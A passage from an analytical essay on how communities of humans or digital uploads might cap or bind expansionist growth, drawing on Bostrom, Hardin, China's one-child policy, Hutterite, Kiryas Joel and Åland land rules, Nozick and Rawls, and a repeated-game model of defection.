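A government can also let communities grow but use taxes and subsidies to change how profitable growth is. Bostrom applies this idea to uploads that outsource most of their thinking and so outcompete whole, conscious minds. He rejects banning this as crude, because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. He would rather tax it and subsidise whole minds, at rates high enough for them to keep thriving.

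Suppose an outsourcing upload earns 120 a year, a whole mind earns 100, and each costs 80 to run. Both spend what is left on making copies, so the outsourcers, with 40 left instead of 20, can multiply twice as fast. If there are equal numbers of both, a tax of 10 on each outsourcer pays for a subsidy of 10 to each whole mind. Each then has 30 left, so both groups can multiply at the same rate.

The tax on each outsourcer is lower when the protected group is a smaller share of the population. If nine tenths of the population are outsourcers, taxing each of them 2 pays for a subsidy of 18 per whole mind, leaving everyone with 38. If only a tenth are outsourcers, the tax has to be 18 each. A government could therefore protect a small minority with a light tax, but stopping a few fast growers early requires a heavy one. It would also have to change the rates whenever the relative size of the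 groups or the technology changed.

Bostrom doesn't think a government would have to favour whole minds everywhere. Many other kinds of agent would be harmless or useful, and some might create more resources than they used. The dangerous ones are those that take over the places where whole minds can live. For these he also considers separate tax codes, restrictions on what they may own, and a ban on creating the most dangerous types.

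A subsidy for whole minds would also reward minds that only appeared to be whole. Uploads could keep a few visible hobbies and outsource everything else, so tax inspectors would have to judge which minds were conscious or playful enough to qualify. The inspectors would need a theory of what makes a life worthwhile before setting a rate.

### Why voluntary limits undo themselves

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that communities can't limit their growth for long just by agreeing to have fewer children. He reasoned that people who ignore an appeal to their conscience will have more children than people who heed it. If their children take after them, each generation will contain a larger share of people who ignore such appeals.

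He credited the argument to the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, who had made it in *The Next Million Years* (1952) and again at a centenary meeting for *On the Origin of Species*. Contraception separates sex from having children, so in Darwin's view later generations will descend increasingly from people who want children for their own sake. He thought it might take hundreds of generations for *Homo progenitivus*, the human who wants offspring, to replace *Homo contracipiens*, the human who uses contraception.

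Hardin added that the argument holds whether parents pass on their attitudes through genes or upbringing, and that anyone who denied both would have trouble explaining the point of education. Instead of relying on conscience, he proposed coercion that a majority agrees to impose on everyone, including itself.

The argument works only if children follow their parents quite closely. Suppose 99% of couples heed the appeal and have two children, while 1% ignore it and have three. If all the children copy their parents, families that ignore the appeal become a majority after twelve generations. If a quarter of the children in three-child families have two children instead, three-child families never exceed 25% of the total. If a third do, the number of three-child families doesn't grow.

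### How closely children follow their parents

In modern populations, the number of children people have is only weakly correlated with the number their parents had. *Is the Relationship between Fertility of Parents and Children Really Weak?* (Murphy, 1999) found that this correlation had grown over time. It was often close to zero in older populations and is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in recent generations in rich countries. Part of the correlation seems to be genetic. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) attributed about 10% of the variation in women's number of children to common genetic variants.

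A correlation of 0.2 has a small effect in any one generation. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three, for an average of two. Three quarters of the next generation then come from families of three, so the average child's parents had 2.5 children. If children move a fifth of the way from the average towards their parents' family size, they will have 2.1 children on average. That is an increase of a tenth of a child in about thirty years, which a rise in housing costs or longer education could easily cancel.

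Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled this race between selection and cultural change in *Correlations in Fertility across Generations*. In their model, the correlation in fertility between generations eventually pushes birth rates up again. Low birth rates last only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing and spreading. So Hardin and Darwin may be right about the direction of selection but wrong about the outcome, because cultural change can be much faster.

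Small, close-knit religious communities fit the argument better. The number of Amish people in North America grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, almost entirely because they have large families and most of their children stay. But family size can fall even in such communities. By the end of the twentieth century, Hutterite families were much smaller than those in the 1953 study Bostrom cites, although their religion had not changed.

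The evidence from human families hardly matters for uploads. If a mind wants to copy itself, its copies will want to as well, so the correlation between parent and child is close to 1 from the start. Uploads could also go through Darwin's hundreds of generations in less than a year. Bostrom notes that error-checking could make copying almost perfectly accurate. He also suggests that an upload could give a trusted copy of its earlier self the power to reverse later changes to its values. This would help restrained and expansionist communities equally to keep their values.

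### China's one-child policy

China made the largest attempt to cap human births. In the early 1970s the government began a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. In 1980 it appealed for most families to be limited to one child, and provinces turned the appeal into their own rules. Couples have been allowed two children since 2016 and three since 2021.

China's one-child policy allowed many couples more than one child. From 1984, many provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. According to *China's Local and National Fertility Policies at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Gu Baochang and colleagues, 2007), by the late 1990s about 35% of the population lived under a strict one-child rule, 54% under the rule that allowed a second child after a daughter, and 11% under rules that allowed two or more children. If every couple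 had obeyed its local rule exactly, women would have averaged just under 1.5 children.

Officials enforced the rules with birth permits, fines, job penalties and, in many places, compulsory sterilisation and abortion. In 1983 alone, doctors in China carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many under a national campaign to meet quotas. Suppes wrote that the authorities had mostly relied on effective pressure from local communities, with some exceptions, but those exceptions were enormous.

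The Chinese government credits its birth policies with preventing about 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) reject this figure in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy*, because birth rates had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1978, before the one-child policy started, and also fell steeply in countries that had no such rule. Assuming that the high birth rates of 1970 would have continued for decades means attributing the whole later decline to the policy.

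Daniel Goodkind (2017) defended large estimates in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*. He compared China with other countries and concluded that by 2015 its population was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would otherwise have been. But he counted every restriction since 1971, including the campaign that preceded the one-child policy. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of the "One-Child Policy" in China*, tried to separate the effects of the campaign and the policy by building a "synthetic China" from data on comparable countries. In their model, the 1970s campaign lowered birth rates a great deal, and the one-child policy added little.

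None of these methods can show for certain what would have happened in China without its policy, but the trend in births after the limit rose supports the lower estimates of the one-child rule's own effect. Births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023, so by then most couples evidently didn't want the children the rule had forbidden. A cap like this is easiest to enforce when most people already want small families, and China's experience is weak evidence of how a community with a duty to grow would respond.

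Under China's one-child policy, most provinces allowed couples from ethnic minorities two children, and some rural and herding families could have three or more. This comes close to a natural experiment in giving communities different caps. Minorities' share of the population rose from 6.7% in the 1982 census to 8.0% in 1990 and 8.9% in 2020.

Much of the early increase came from people changing their official ethnicity, not from births. The number of people recorded as Manchu rose from 4.3 million in 1982 to 9.8 million in 1990, a larger rise than births could explain. After the Cultural Revolution, the government let people with minority ancestry make this change, which could bring looser birth limits and extra points in university entrance exams.

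The minority population grew from 67 million in 1982 to 91 million in 1990. If it had grown at 2% a year through births, which is faster than the Han majority grew, it would have reached about 79 million. By this rough calculation, the other 12 million or so would be people who changed category. Births alone would have raised the minority share from 6.7% to about 7.0%, and reclassification would account for the remaining percentage point.

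From 1990 to 2020 the minority share rose by less than one percentage point. By the share formula, minorities grew about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population, and at that pace they would need more than 600 years to become half of it. Part of this gap comes from how children are registered, since parents in mixed marriages can choose either ethnicity for a child and often choose the minority one. The case shows that a more lenient cap for some groups can change a population's make-up, though slowly among humans, and can also attract people into the favoured group.

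A state that sets separate limits for each group can also tighten the limit for just one. In Xinjiang, in far western China, officials began enforcing birth limits much more harshly in 2017, particularly among the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The region's official birth rate fell by about half in two years. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office reported credible indications of coercive birth control there, which the Chinese government denies.

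### What a working cap still selects for

Even a cap that everyone obeys leaves communities competing in other ways, and they will do more of whatever the cap doesn't count.

A community with a tenth of the people can still gain most of the wealth, as Hazel did, and use it to influence laws and culture. Among digital minds, a cap on numbers would favour bigger and faster ones. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run thousands of times faster than human brains. Suppose each community is limited to 100 minds, and one runs its minds at human speed while another runs them a thousand times faster. Each calendar year, the faster community would live through 100,000 years of thought and the slower one 100.

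**Conversion.** If a cap limits births, a community can still grow by persuading other people's children to join. But communities that rely on conversion alone rarely last. The Shakers, an American sect whose members were celibate, attracted several thousand people in the nineteenth century, and only a handful remain. More effective persuasion could make such communities last longer, and a community that could no longer grow by copying would have more reason to invest in it. Bostrom and Shulman worry that powerful AI systems could easily persuade humans, and propose that people use AI guardians to protect themselves from manipulation.

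A cap on energy or hardware favors minds that get the most from each unit. Inside a community with a fixed energy budget, minds that need less power can multiply until they use the whole budget, which puts minds that spend energy on music or play at a disadvantage. The result is a smaller version of the world of unbroken drudgery that Bostrom describes. The cap does stop one community's efficient minds from taking another's resources, so each community can decide whether to protect its members who spend energy on music or play.

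**Evasion.** Strict limits favour people who are good at getting around them, as China's one-child policy showed. The 2010 census found about 13 million people with no household registration, many of them born outside the rules. Huang, Lei and Zhao (2016), in *One-Child Policy and the Rise of Man-Made Twins*, attributed at least a third of the increase in reported twins since the 1970s to the policy. Some parents took fertility drugs, and some registered children born at different times as twins. Others made sure that their one permitted child was a boy. By 2010 there were about 118 reported newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105, although part of the gap came from parents not reporting the births of girls. Rich families could pay the fine and have more children. The film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan, more than a million US dollars,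 for having three.

Uploads would be harder to count than children. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search private computers and then erase its memory of everything except evidence of a crime, but they also expect encryption to make some things easier to hide. Missing one upload could also add far more people than missing one child, because an upload that doubled every day would have a billion copies within a month if it could find enough hardware to run them.

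## Binding communities to fixed territories

Territorial binding is appealing because inspectors may be able to watch a border even when they can't reliably count births or copies. It also leaves families free to decide how many children to have. But it goes further than making shares inalienable, because it stops a community from acquiring more land even when a neighbour wants to sell.

### Who pays for crowding

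A community that grows but can't spread becomes denser. If its population grows at a rate g, land per person after t years is the starting amount multiplied by e^(−gt). At 1% a year, each person has half as much land after about 69 years and 1/148 as much after 500. If everyone started with a hectare, their descendants would have 67 square metres each after 500 years, about the floor area of a small flat. Uploads that doubled in number every day would reach that density in about a week.

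Crowding slows a community's growth only when it leads people to have fewer children, die younger or leave. This happens fairly soon in a community that feeds itself from its own fields, but a town that earns money elsewhere and buys its food can keep growing for much longer.

The burden doesn't fall evenly within the community either. Scarce land means higher rents, so people who already own land gain while the young pay more. If the community owns its land jointly, each couple bears only a small part of the crowding its own children cause, as with the common pasture Lueck and Miceli describe.

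Neighbours are affected too if people can move. Suppose two communities, Larch and Willow, each have 1,000 people and 1,000 hectares. Larch's population grows 1% a year, Willow's stays the same, and neither may acquire the other's land. The table shows their position after a century.

| Rule about moving | Land per person in Larch | Land per person in Willow | Who lives in Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
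| Nobody may move | 0.37 hectares | 1 hectare | 1,000 Willow people |
| Anyone may move, and newcomers keep Larch's customs | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1,000 Willow people and 859 Larch people |
| Enough people move to hold Larch at 1,000, and newcomers adopt Willow's customs | 1 | 0.5 | 2,000 people with Willow's customs |

With closed borders, the whole burden of Larch's growth falls on its own members, including those who would rather live elsewhere. In the second case, people move until both places are equally crowded, and after 110 years people with Larch's customs are a majority in Willow. The border then protects very little that Willow's founders cared about. In the third case, Willow's customs survive, but Willow takes all the crowding and Larch is never under pressure to slow its growth.

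A right to leave Larch is of little use unless another community must admit those who leave. But if Willow must admit them, it bears the burden of Larch's growth. Nozick, Alexander and Rawls deal with this conflict differently.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick supposes that anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power and may leave for worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Everyone in a stable world therefore thinks it is the best available, and because people disagree about what is best, there will be many such worlds. In the real-world version, communities take the place of worlds, and a minimal state protects people and property but doesn't tell communities how to live.

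The philosopher Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out two differences between imagined worlds and real communities. Moving takes no effort or money in the thought experiment but a great deal of both in real life, so people may stay in a community they dislike. Real communities can also interfere with one another, unlike imagined worlds, so a community may last only because someone coerces its members. Land is a further difference. It is limited, whereas people can imagine any number of worlds without one world's growth taking anything from another.

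Nozick sorts utopians by how they treat people who disagree with them. Imperialistic utopians want to force everyone into their own kind of community, missionary utopians want to persuade everyone to join, and existential utopians only want their community to exist for those who choose it. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) explains that missionary and existential utopians have reason to support Nozick's framework, but imperialistic ones don't. Nozick accepts that he can't satisfy the imperialists, and his state would stop them from seizing other communities' people or property.

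The tenth community in the archipelago is not imperialistic in this sense, because it forces nobody to join and may not even want converts. It wants land for its children and is willing to pay for it. Nozick's framework forbids conquest, but it gives nobody the right to stop a willing seller, for the same reason that nobody may stop a fan from paying Wilt Chamberlain.

Communities inside Nozick's framework may be as strict as their members agree to be, so the other nine could still each adopt a charter that keeps land in common ownership and admits only people who accept local customs. Together, these charters would confine the tenth community without naming it. But later members could vote to change their charter and sell land, and Nozick's state would then have to protect the buyer.

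The political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubts that such a state could stay out of communities' affairs. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he argues that its taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and that a state which guarantees the right to leave has to decide what that right requires. Kukathas would prefer no state at all, but then nobody could stop the imperialists.

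### What UniGov would have to do when the islands run out

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* begins with the liberal idea that people may do what they like as long as they harm nobody. Filling the last empty island doesn't count as a harm under the rules of UniGov, its central authority.

Fixed territories cause no trouble while empty islands remain, because a crowded community can ask for a ship. Once the islands are gone, UniGov has to decide whether communities may buy land from one another, and what its free ticket out means for someone no other colony will admit.

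The number of people leaving might be manageable. After four generations, the tenth community has 16 times its original population. If a tenth of those people want to leave, they would fill more than one and a half communities of the original size. Spread evenly over the other nine, they would add about 18% to each. Most would leave because they disliked the tenth community's way of life, so they would probably adopt their hosts' habits. But each of the nine would prefer the others to take them, so UniGov would need the authority to assign places, which is a much larger job than running ships and keeping the peace.

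### Rawls on a people's land and numbers

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls holds each people responsible for its own territory and population size. By a "people" he means a society with its own government and a shared political life, and the government acts on the people's behalf in managing both. He argues that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent looks after it and bears the loss for failing to. A people's territory has to support it indefinitely, so the people should be that agent. In his view, a people that outgrows its land may not make up the shortfall by conquest or by moving into another people's territory without that people's consent.

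Rawls illustrates this with two societies that treat women justly and begin with fast-growing populations. In one, women flourish in politics and business, and population growth gradually falls to zero. In the other, religious and social values that women freely hold keep families large. Decades later the first society is richer. Rawls doesn't think this difference in wealth means it owes the second society anything, since each made its own choice and both can meet their members' basic needs.

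He also gives a people a qualified right to limit immigration, though he expects few to need it. He thinks people emigrate mainly because of persecution, famine, bad government and population pressure, and that these would largely disappear in a world of well-governed peoples. He expects equal rights for women to relieve population pressure. This is plausible for many countries, but it doesn't help with the second society in his example, where women already have those rights and still want large families.

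Rawls's comparison with property is controversial. Crooked Timber's *Is territorial possession a form of property?* quotes Samuel Freeman, who defends Rawls by denying that a people's control of its territory is property. Freeman holds that control of territory, unlike property, doesn't depend on cooperative institutions, and so gives no basis for redistributing resources worldwide. Rawls could agree with Freeman and keep his argument about incentives, because that argument requires only that some agent bear the loss if the territory deteriorates.

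A more serious problem is that the people who bear the loss are not the ones who made the decisions. Grandchildren live with the crowding that results from their grandparents' choice to have large families. Borders also make a difference that no generation chose, and Rawls admits that they are often arbitrary. If Larch had started with 4,000 hectares instead of 1,000, it could have grown at 1% a year for another 139 years before becoming as crowded.

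### Hutterite colonies in Alberta

The Hutterites have long grown without conquest. Communal property distinguishes them from other Anabaptists, according to ABlawg (2009), a blog run by the University of Calgary's law faculty. In the mid-twentieth century their numbers grew by about 4% a year. At that rate a colony, which usually has 75 to 150 members, doubles in about 17 years, then buys land for a daughter colony and divides.

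Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites in 1942 and replaced the ban with the Communal Property Act in 1947. The act limited a new colony to 6,400 acres. According to History of Rights, new colonies had to be at least forty miles from existing ones and needed a provincial board's permission to buy land. The official reasons were that farmers couldn't outbid people who lived so cheaply, and that colonies might take over large stretches of farmland. Later limits depended on the soil. A member of the provincial legislature recalled them as 12, 16 or 24 sections (about 7,700 to 15,400 acres).

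Hutterites challenged the law in court, arguing that it dealt with religion, which only the federal Parliament could regulate. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this argument in *Walter v Attorney-General of Alberta* (1969). According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case*, the Court found that the act concerned land ownership, which is a provincial matter. It did not decide whether the law was fair. Justice Martland, who wrote the judgment, defined religion in law as a matter of faith and worship, but for Hutterites, holding land in common is part of their faith.

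Alberta's next government adopted a provincial Bill of Rights, and its lawyers concluded that the Communal Property Act conflicted with it. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta (1972) debated repeal that November. A committee had received about 130 submissions, and one member said 84% of the signatories wanted to keep some control. Gordon Taylor, who represented Drumheller, complained that ordinary farmers couldn't compete with families who did without cars, radios and new clothes. A school board in his area had warned that it couldn't keep its schools running if another colony replaced 15 or 20 farms. Another member, Henderson, pointed out that the Bill of Rights let the legislature keep a discriminatory law by saying so openly, so repeal wasn't legally required. He still voted for repeal because he thought the act was discriminatory.

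The bill passed. The committee recommended guidelines in place of the limits: colonies should be about 15 miles apart, their land should be in one block, and eight sections of the best land should be enough for each. Nobody could enforce the guidelines, but the Hutterites' committee of elders, which had to approve every new colony, had agreed to them. Taylor said one colony had already broken the distance guideline.

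The acreage limits seem to have achieved little, judging by figures from a committee member named French. Montana had no restrictions, and its 22 colonies averaged 10,920 acres. Saskatchewan, which relied on an agreement about size and location, had 30 colonies averaging about 16 sections, or 10,240 acres. French, who was partly relying on memory, thought Alberta's average was about the same. The pattern makes sense because Hutterites divide their colonies for social reasons long before they run out of land they could buy, so growth added colonies rather than making them larger.

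The distance rule was the part of the law that blocked new colonies. Alberta Hutterites responded by founding daughter colonies in Montana and, from 1952, in Saskatchewan, while continuing to found colonies in Alberta wherever they could get permission. The law moved part of their growth to places whose governments then had to work out their own rules, but it probably did little to reduce total growth. Alberta now has more Hutterite colonies than any other province or state.

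### Kiryas Joel and the Town of Palm Tree

The village of Kiryas Joel lies about 50 miles north of New York City. Members of the Satmar movement, a strictly Orthodox Hasidic group, founded it in the 1970s inside the town of Monroe. Satmar Jews tend to marry young and have large families. In the 2010s, the village tried to annex 507 acres of Monroe. Monroe refused but agreed to a smaller annexation of 164 acres, and both decisions led to lawsuits.

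The two sides settled in 2017. The Photo News' *The settlement in support of the new Town of Palm Tree* (2017) reproduces the terms. Kiryas Joel would leave Monroe and become its own town, Palm Tree, with the 164 acres and another 56. For ten years it would not encourage or help with annexations from Monroe or the neighbouring town of Blooming Grove, or with the creation of new villages in Monroe. Its opponents would drop their lawsuits and would not oppose reasonable residential zoning inside the new town.

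Monroe's other residents had a strong reason to agree. The Economist's *The parting of Monroe* (2017) cites an estimate that more than half of the town's voters would be Hasidic by 2021. Separation let the slower-growing group regain control of its town hall, although Monroe would lose 10% of its tax revenue. The Photo News' *Court affirms agreement between United Monroe, Preserve Hudson Valley and Kiryas Joel* (2018) reports that 83% of Monroe's voters approved the new town in November 2017 and that a judge turned the settlement into a court order the following summer. Unlike Alberta's law, this was a limit the growing community accepted in exchange for something it wanted.

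The settlement binds a local government but not its residents. Federal law forbids sellers from refusing a buyer because of religion, so Hasidic families could keep buying houses nearby, and The Economist found that they were already moving into neighbouring towns. In 2018, a few landowners petitioned to form a new religious village in Monroe. The settlement barred Kiryas Joel from supporting the effort but didn't prevent others from attempting it.

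The agreement also leaves out Woodbury, the town on the other side. Several petitions have since sought to annex land there into Kiryas Joel and Palm Tree. News 12's *Nearly 500 acres of Woodbury targeted* (Gomez, 2026) describes petitions for about 197 and 22 acres. Both had been withdrawn by the end of August 2026, and a new one asks for 497.83 acres. When Kiryas Joel withdrew an earlier petition, Woodbury's village mayor predicted that it wouldn't be the last (The Photo News, *Village of Kiryas Joel withdraws petition to annex Ace Farm*). The ten-year limit on annexing land from Monroe and Blooming Grove expires at the start of 2029, because Palm Tree became a town in 2019.

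Crowding has not slowed the village's growth so far. Gomez gives census estimates of roughly 33,000 people in 2020 and more than 47,000 in 2025, a rise of about 43%, or about 7% a year. At that rate, land per person halves in ten years. Census Reporter's *Kiryas Joel, NY* gives an area of 1.5 square miles and a density of 26,623 people per square mile, close to that of New York City. That density is based on a multi-year average population well below the latest estimate. The land in the new petition would enlarge the village by about half, but at the recent rate of growth the village would be as crowded as before in about six years.

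Residents bear much of the cost through high home prices. In 2023 the median home in Kiryas Joel was worth $685,800, about 16 times the median household income of $43,171, according to Data USA's *Kiryas Joel, NY*. The ratio for the United States as a whole was about 4. Two fifths of residents were below the poverty line, partly because half the population is 15 or younger and many men spend years in religious study. High prices have benefited people who bought homes early, but young couples now have to pay them.

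### Åland's land rules

Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland with about 30,000 inhabitants, most of whom speak Swedish. It belongs to Finland, where Swedish-speakers are a small minority. In a history of the land rules, Williams (2007) reports that the number of Finnish-speakers on the islands grew from about 200 in 1880 to more than 1,300 in 1914. On the mainland, the Swedish-speaking share of the population fell from 14% to 11% between 1880 and 1920. Ålanders feared the same decline and asked to join Sweden.

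In 1921, the Council of the League of Nations gave Finland sovereignty over the Åland Islands on condition that it protect the islanders' language and culture. Finland also had to keep land in the islanders' possession. At first, outsiders could buy land, but any resident, the municipality or the provincial council could then buy it from them, at a price set by a court if the parties disagreed. This protection depended largely on residents finding out about each sale and acting on it.

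The Finnish and Åland parliaments made the rule stricter over the next seventy years. Since 1951, people without the "right of domicile" have needed the Åland government's permission to buy or lease land. A 1975 law gave buyers three months to apply and required a forced auction if they failed to apply or were refused. It treated purchases through a front man in the same way. In 1991, a new autonomy act added a language test for the right of domicile, and an amendment to the land law limited the exemption for inherited land to direct descendants and surviving spouses.

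Under Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021), the Åland government must normally grant the right of domicile to any Finnish citizen who has lived there for five consecutive years and speaks satisfactory Swedish. Only people with this right can vote in Åland Parliament elections. They pass it on to children who live on the islands, and according to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*, they lose it after more than five years away.

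A Finnish-speaker can still move to Åland, find a flat and work, but has to learn Swedish to vote in local elections or buy land freely. Åland Living's *Buy property* explains that the government almost always lets newcomers buy land for a home of their own, and that they can usually buy shares in a housing company without a permit. In the example of Larch and Willow, these rules are an attempt to turn the second case into the third, in which newcomers take up Willow's customs.

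Swedish is still the first language of more than four fifths of Åland's people. Finnish is the first language of about one in twenty, roughly the same proportion as in 1914, while the Swedish-speaking share of Finland's population has fallen to about 5%. The land rules don't explain all of this difference. Åland also has Swedish-language schools, its own parliament and close ties to Sweden, and many mainland Swedish-speakers emigrated or married Finnish-speakers. It is hard to tell how much the land rules contributed, because there is no comparable territory without them.

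The rules leave owners who want to sell with fewer possible buyers, and a niece who inherits a house may need permission to keep it. When Finland joined the European Union, it had to negotiate an exemption from EU rules that let citizens buy property in other member countries. Williams thinks human rights law is a greater challenge because people who are refused land can bring a case against Finland. He recommends checking periodically that the restrictions are still proportionate to their purpose. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka defends land restrictions of this kind for minority cultures.

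### Binding a fast-growing group or shielding a slow-growing one

Alberta and the Monroe settlement tried to bind a fast-growing community, while Åland protects one that feared being outnumbered. Binding a group requires enforcing the rule wherever its members go, but protecting a territory requires enforcing it only there, against all outsiders. The protected community also pays part of the cost through lower land prices, and the people it turns away can go elsewhere.

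Rules that protect a community's land from outsiders have been far more stable than rules that confine a growing community. Åland's rules have lasted for more than a century and outlasted the League of Nations, which required them. Alberta's act lasted 25 years. Kiryas Joel's restriction is still in force, but within seven years of the new town's creation, landowners were asking to annex land on its unprotected side. The difference is partly due to who gains and who loses from each kind of rule. Ålanders care a great deal about their land rules and can veto changes to them, while the Finns who would like to buy there are scattered and lose little. A rule that confines a community puts nearly all of its burden on one close-knit group, which has more children to house every year and a strong reason to challenge the rule in court, vote to repeal it or move to the next town.

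Åland is a fairly easy test of territorial protections, though, because Finnish-speakers were never a single community with a mission to settle the islands, and Finland had accepted the rules in return for sovereignty. These protections depend on whoever enforces them, as Native American landowners found when US officials lifted the ban on land sales early. Between star systems, a strong defensive advantage might let communities protect their own territory without an outside enforcer, but no community on Earth can count on that.

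Protecting a territory from outsiders also does nothing to limit population growth inside it. In Åland, children with a parent who has the right of domicile get it automatically if they live there and are Finnish citizens. If a few hundred islanders began having six children each and the rest had two, the descendants of the larger families would eventually hold most of the votes, and the land rules would protect them too.

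When one community protects its land, growth shifts to communities that don't. In the archipelago, if one of the nine slow-growing communities adopts Åland's rules, the tenth community can still buy land from the other eight. As more of them adopt the rules, the remaining sellers face more buyers, until they either sell all their land or adopt the rules too. If all nine adopt them, the tenth community has to live on the land it has, as if a law had banned its expansion. Its members could still leave one by one if the host communities admitted them as Åland does and they were willing to learn local customs. This would not help a community that regarded growth as a duty, because the people who left would stop being part of it.

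## Why parties would break the limits and who could stop them

Under all three remedies, a community can gain by breaking an agreed limit while others keep to it, which game theorists call defection. If nine communities agree to leave an island empty, the tenth can settle it without a race, and if nine limit their numbers, the tenth gains on them faster. Whether a community defects depends on what it can gain before the others respond, how much their response would hurt it, and how much it cares about the future.

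### When keeping to a limit pays

The choice to comply or defect can be modeled as a repeated game. In each period, a community receives R if everyone complies, T if it alone defects, and P if everyone defects and the race resumes, where T > R > P. If the others drop the limit k periods after a community defects, the defector gets T for k periods and P in every period after that.

The weight on the next period, δ, lies between 0 and 1. At a δ of 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for nine tenths as much as the same payoff now. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth [T − δ^k × (T − P)]/(1 − δ). Complying is therefore at least as good as defecting if

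δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the others respond after one period, δ has to be at least 0.5. If they take ten periods, δ has to be at least about 0.93, because the defector keeps its advantage for longer before being punished.

| Periods before the others respond | Lowest δ at which complying pays | Defector's share of all resources by then |
|---|---|---|
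| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 99.9% |

The last column shows a case outside the game, whose payoffs never change. In this case, the defector starts with 1 of 1,000 units of resources and doubles its holdings every period, while everyone else's stay the same. After ten doublings it holds 1,024 units, more than the others' 999. From then on they may be unable to punish the defector, so its patience no longer matters.

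The others have to act well before the tenth doubling. If they need three times the defector's resources to force it back, they must act before the defector reaches 333 units, between the eighth and ninth doublings. If they are willing to commit only a tenth of what they own, they must act around the fifth doubling. Five doublings take about 87 years at 4% a year, the rate at which the Hutterites once grew, but would take only five days for uploads that copied themselves daily.

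The threat to drop the limits also has to leave a community worse off than keeping the agreement. A community that would win an unrestricted race may prefer the race to the agreement, which makes P higher than R. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 4, the right-hand side of the condition is 2, so the condition cannot be met because δ can never exceed 1. The threat may therefore deter slow communities but not the fastest one, which the limits are meant to restrain. To deter that community, someone must be able to impose a penalty worse for it than the race.

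Others may miss a defection altogether. If they notice only a fraction q of defections, the condition becomes q × δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the first example, if the others notice fewer than half of all defections, even the most patient community does better by defecting. Chinese officials missed millions of births, and uploads would be easier to hide.

Punishment also hurts those who carry it out. If nine communities catch the tenth cheating and respond by dropping the limits, everybody's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The nine therefore have a reason to forgive the tenth, and the tenth can foresee this. A punishment aimed only at the defector avoids that problem, but each of the nine would rather leave the burden to the other eight.

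The fishers of Alanya had few of these difficulties. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user the same morning, and one stolen catch did not help him take over the bay. Limits on growth are much harder to enforce because a party that gets away with breaking them becomes stronger. Assadi's three conditions for avoiding a future decided by competition (world government, strong coordination and strong defensive advantage) each address part of this problem.

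### What a singleton could reach

A singleton can respond without anyone's consent and punish the defector without hurting everyone else. How quickly it can respond depends on distance. Forethought's essay on governing space probes cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so one government could plausibly run the whole solar system. The nearest other star is more than four light-years away, so a colony there would be too far away for an empire like those to control. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

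Assadi describes two ways a world government could arise. States could hand over power gradually, but today's international bodies can't use force against a state that defies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but that is a fairly weak penalty. Or one country could grow far ahead of the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi thinks a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. In that case, the country enforcing the limits would be the one that had already won the growth race they were meant to prevent.

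The power to enforce limits is easy to abuse, as the enforcement of birth limits in Xinjiang suggests. Inspectors who could find secret copying could also find political opponents, who would have nowhere to emigrate.

Suppose a well-run singleton has a 1% chance of turning bad in any century, and nobody can remove it once it does. The chance that it is still well run is about 90% after 1,000 years and 37% after 10,000 years. The 1% is invented, but with any fixed risk per century, the chance that the singleton stays well run keeps falling. A singleton has to last to do more than postpone expansionist selection, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to turn bad.

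### Agreements without a common ruler

Communities could instead enforce limits on one another by treaty. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a bargain would. Fearon's explanations include private information and the difficulty of making binding promises, and both apply to limits on growth.

Two countries that agreed on who would probably win a war could divide what they were disputing to reflect those odds and avoid the losses of war. But each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and revealing them can be dangerous. The United States could hardly prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without giving away information that would help an attacker find them. A community that wanted to prove it was running only 100 digital minds would face the same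 problem, since inspectors who counted the minds might also learn what the minds were working on.

Cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a community might one day use one to prove that it was under its cap. Assadi also mentions reliable lie detectors and artificial agents whose intentions are easier to read than a human's. But he thinks the same technology could make deception more effective, and he sees no good reason for confidence either way.

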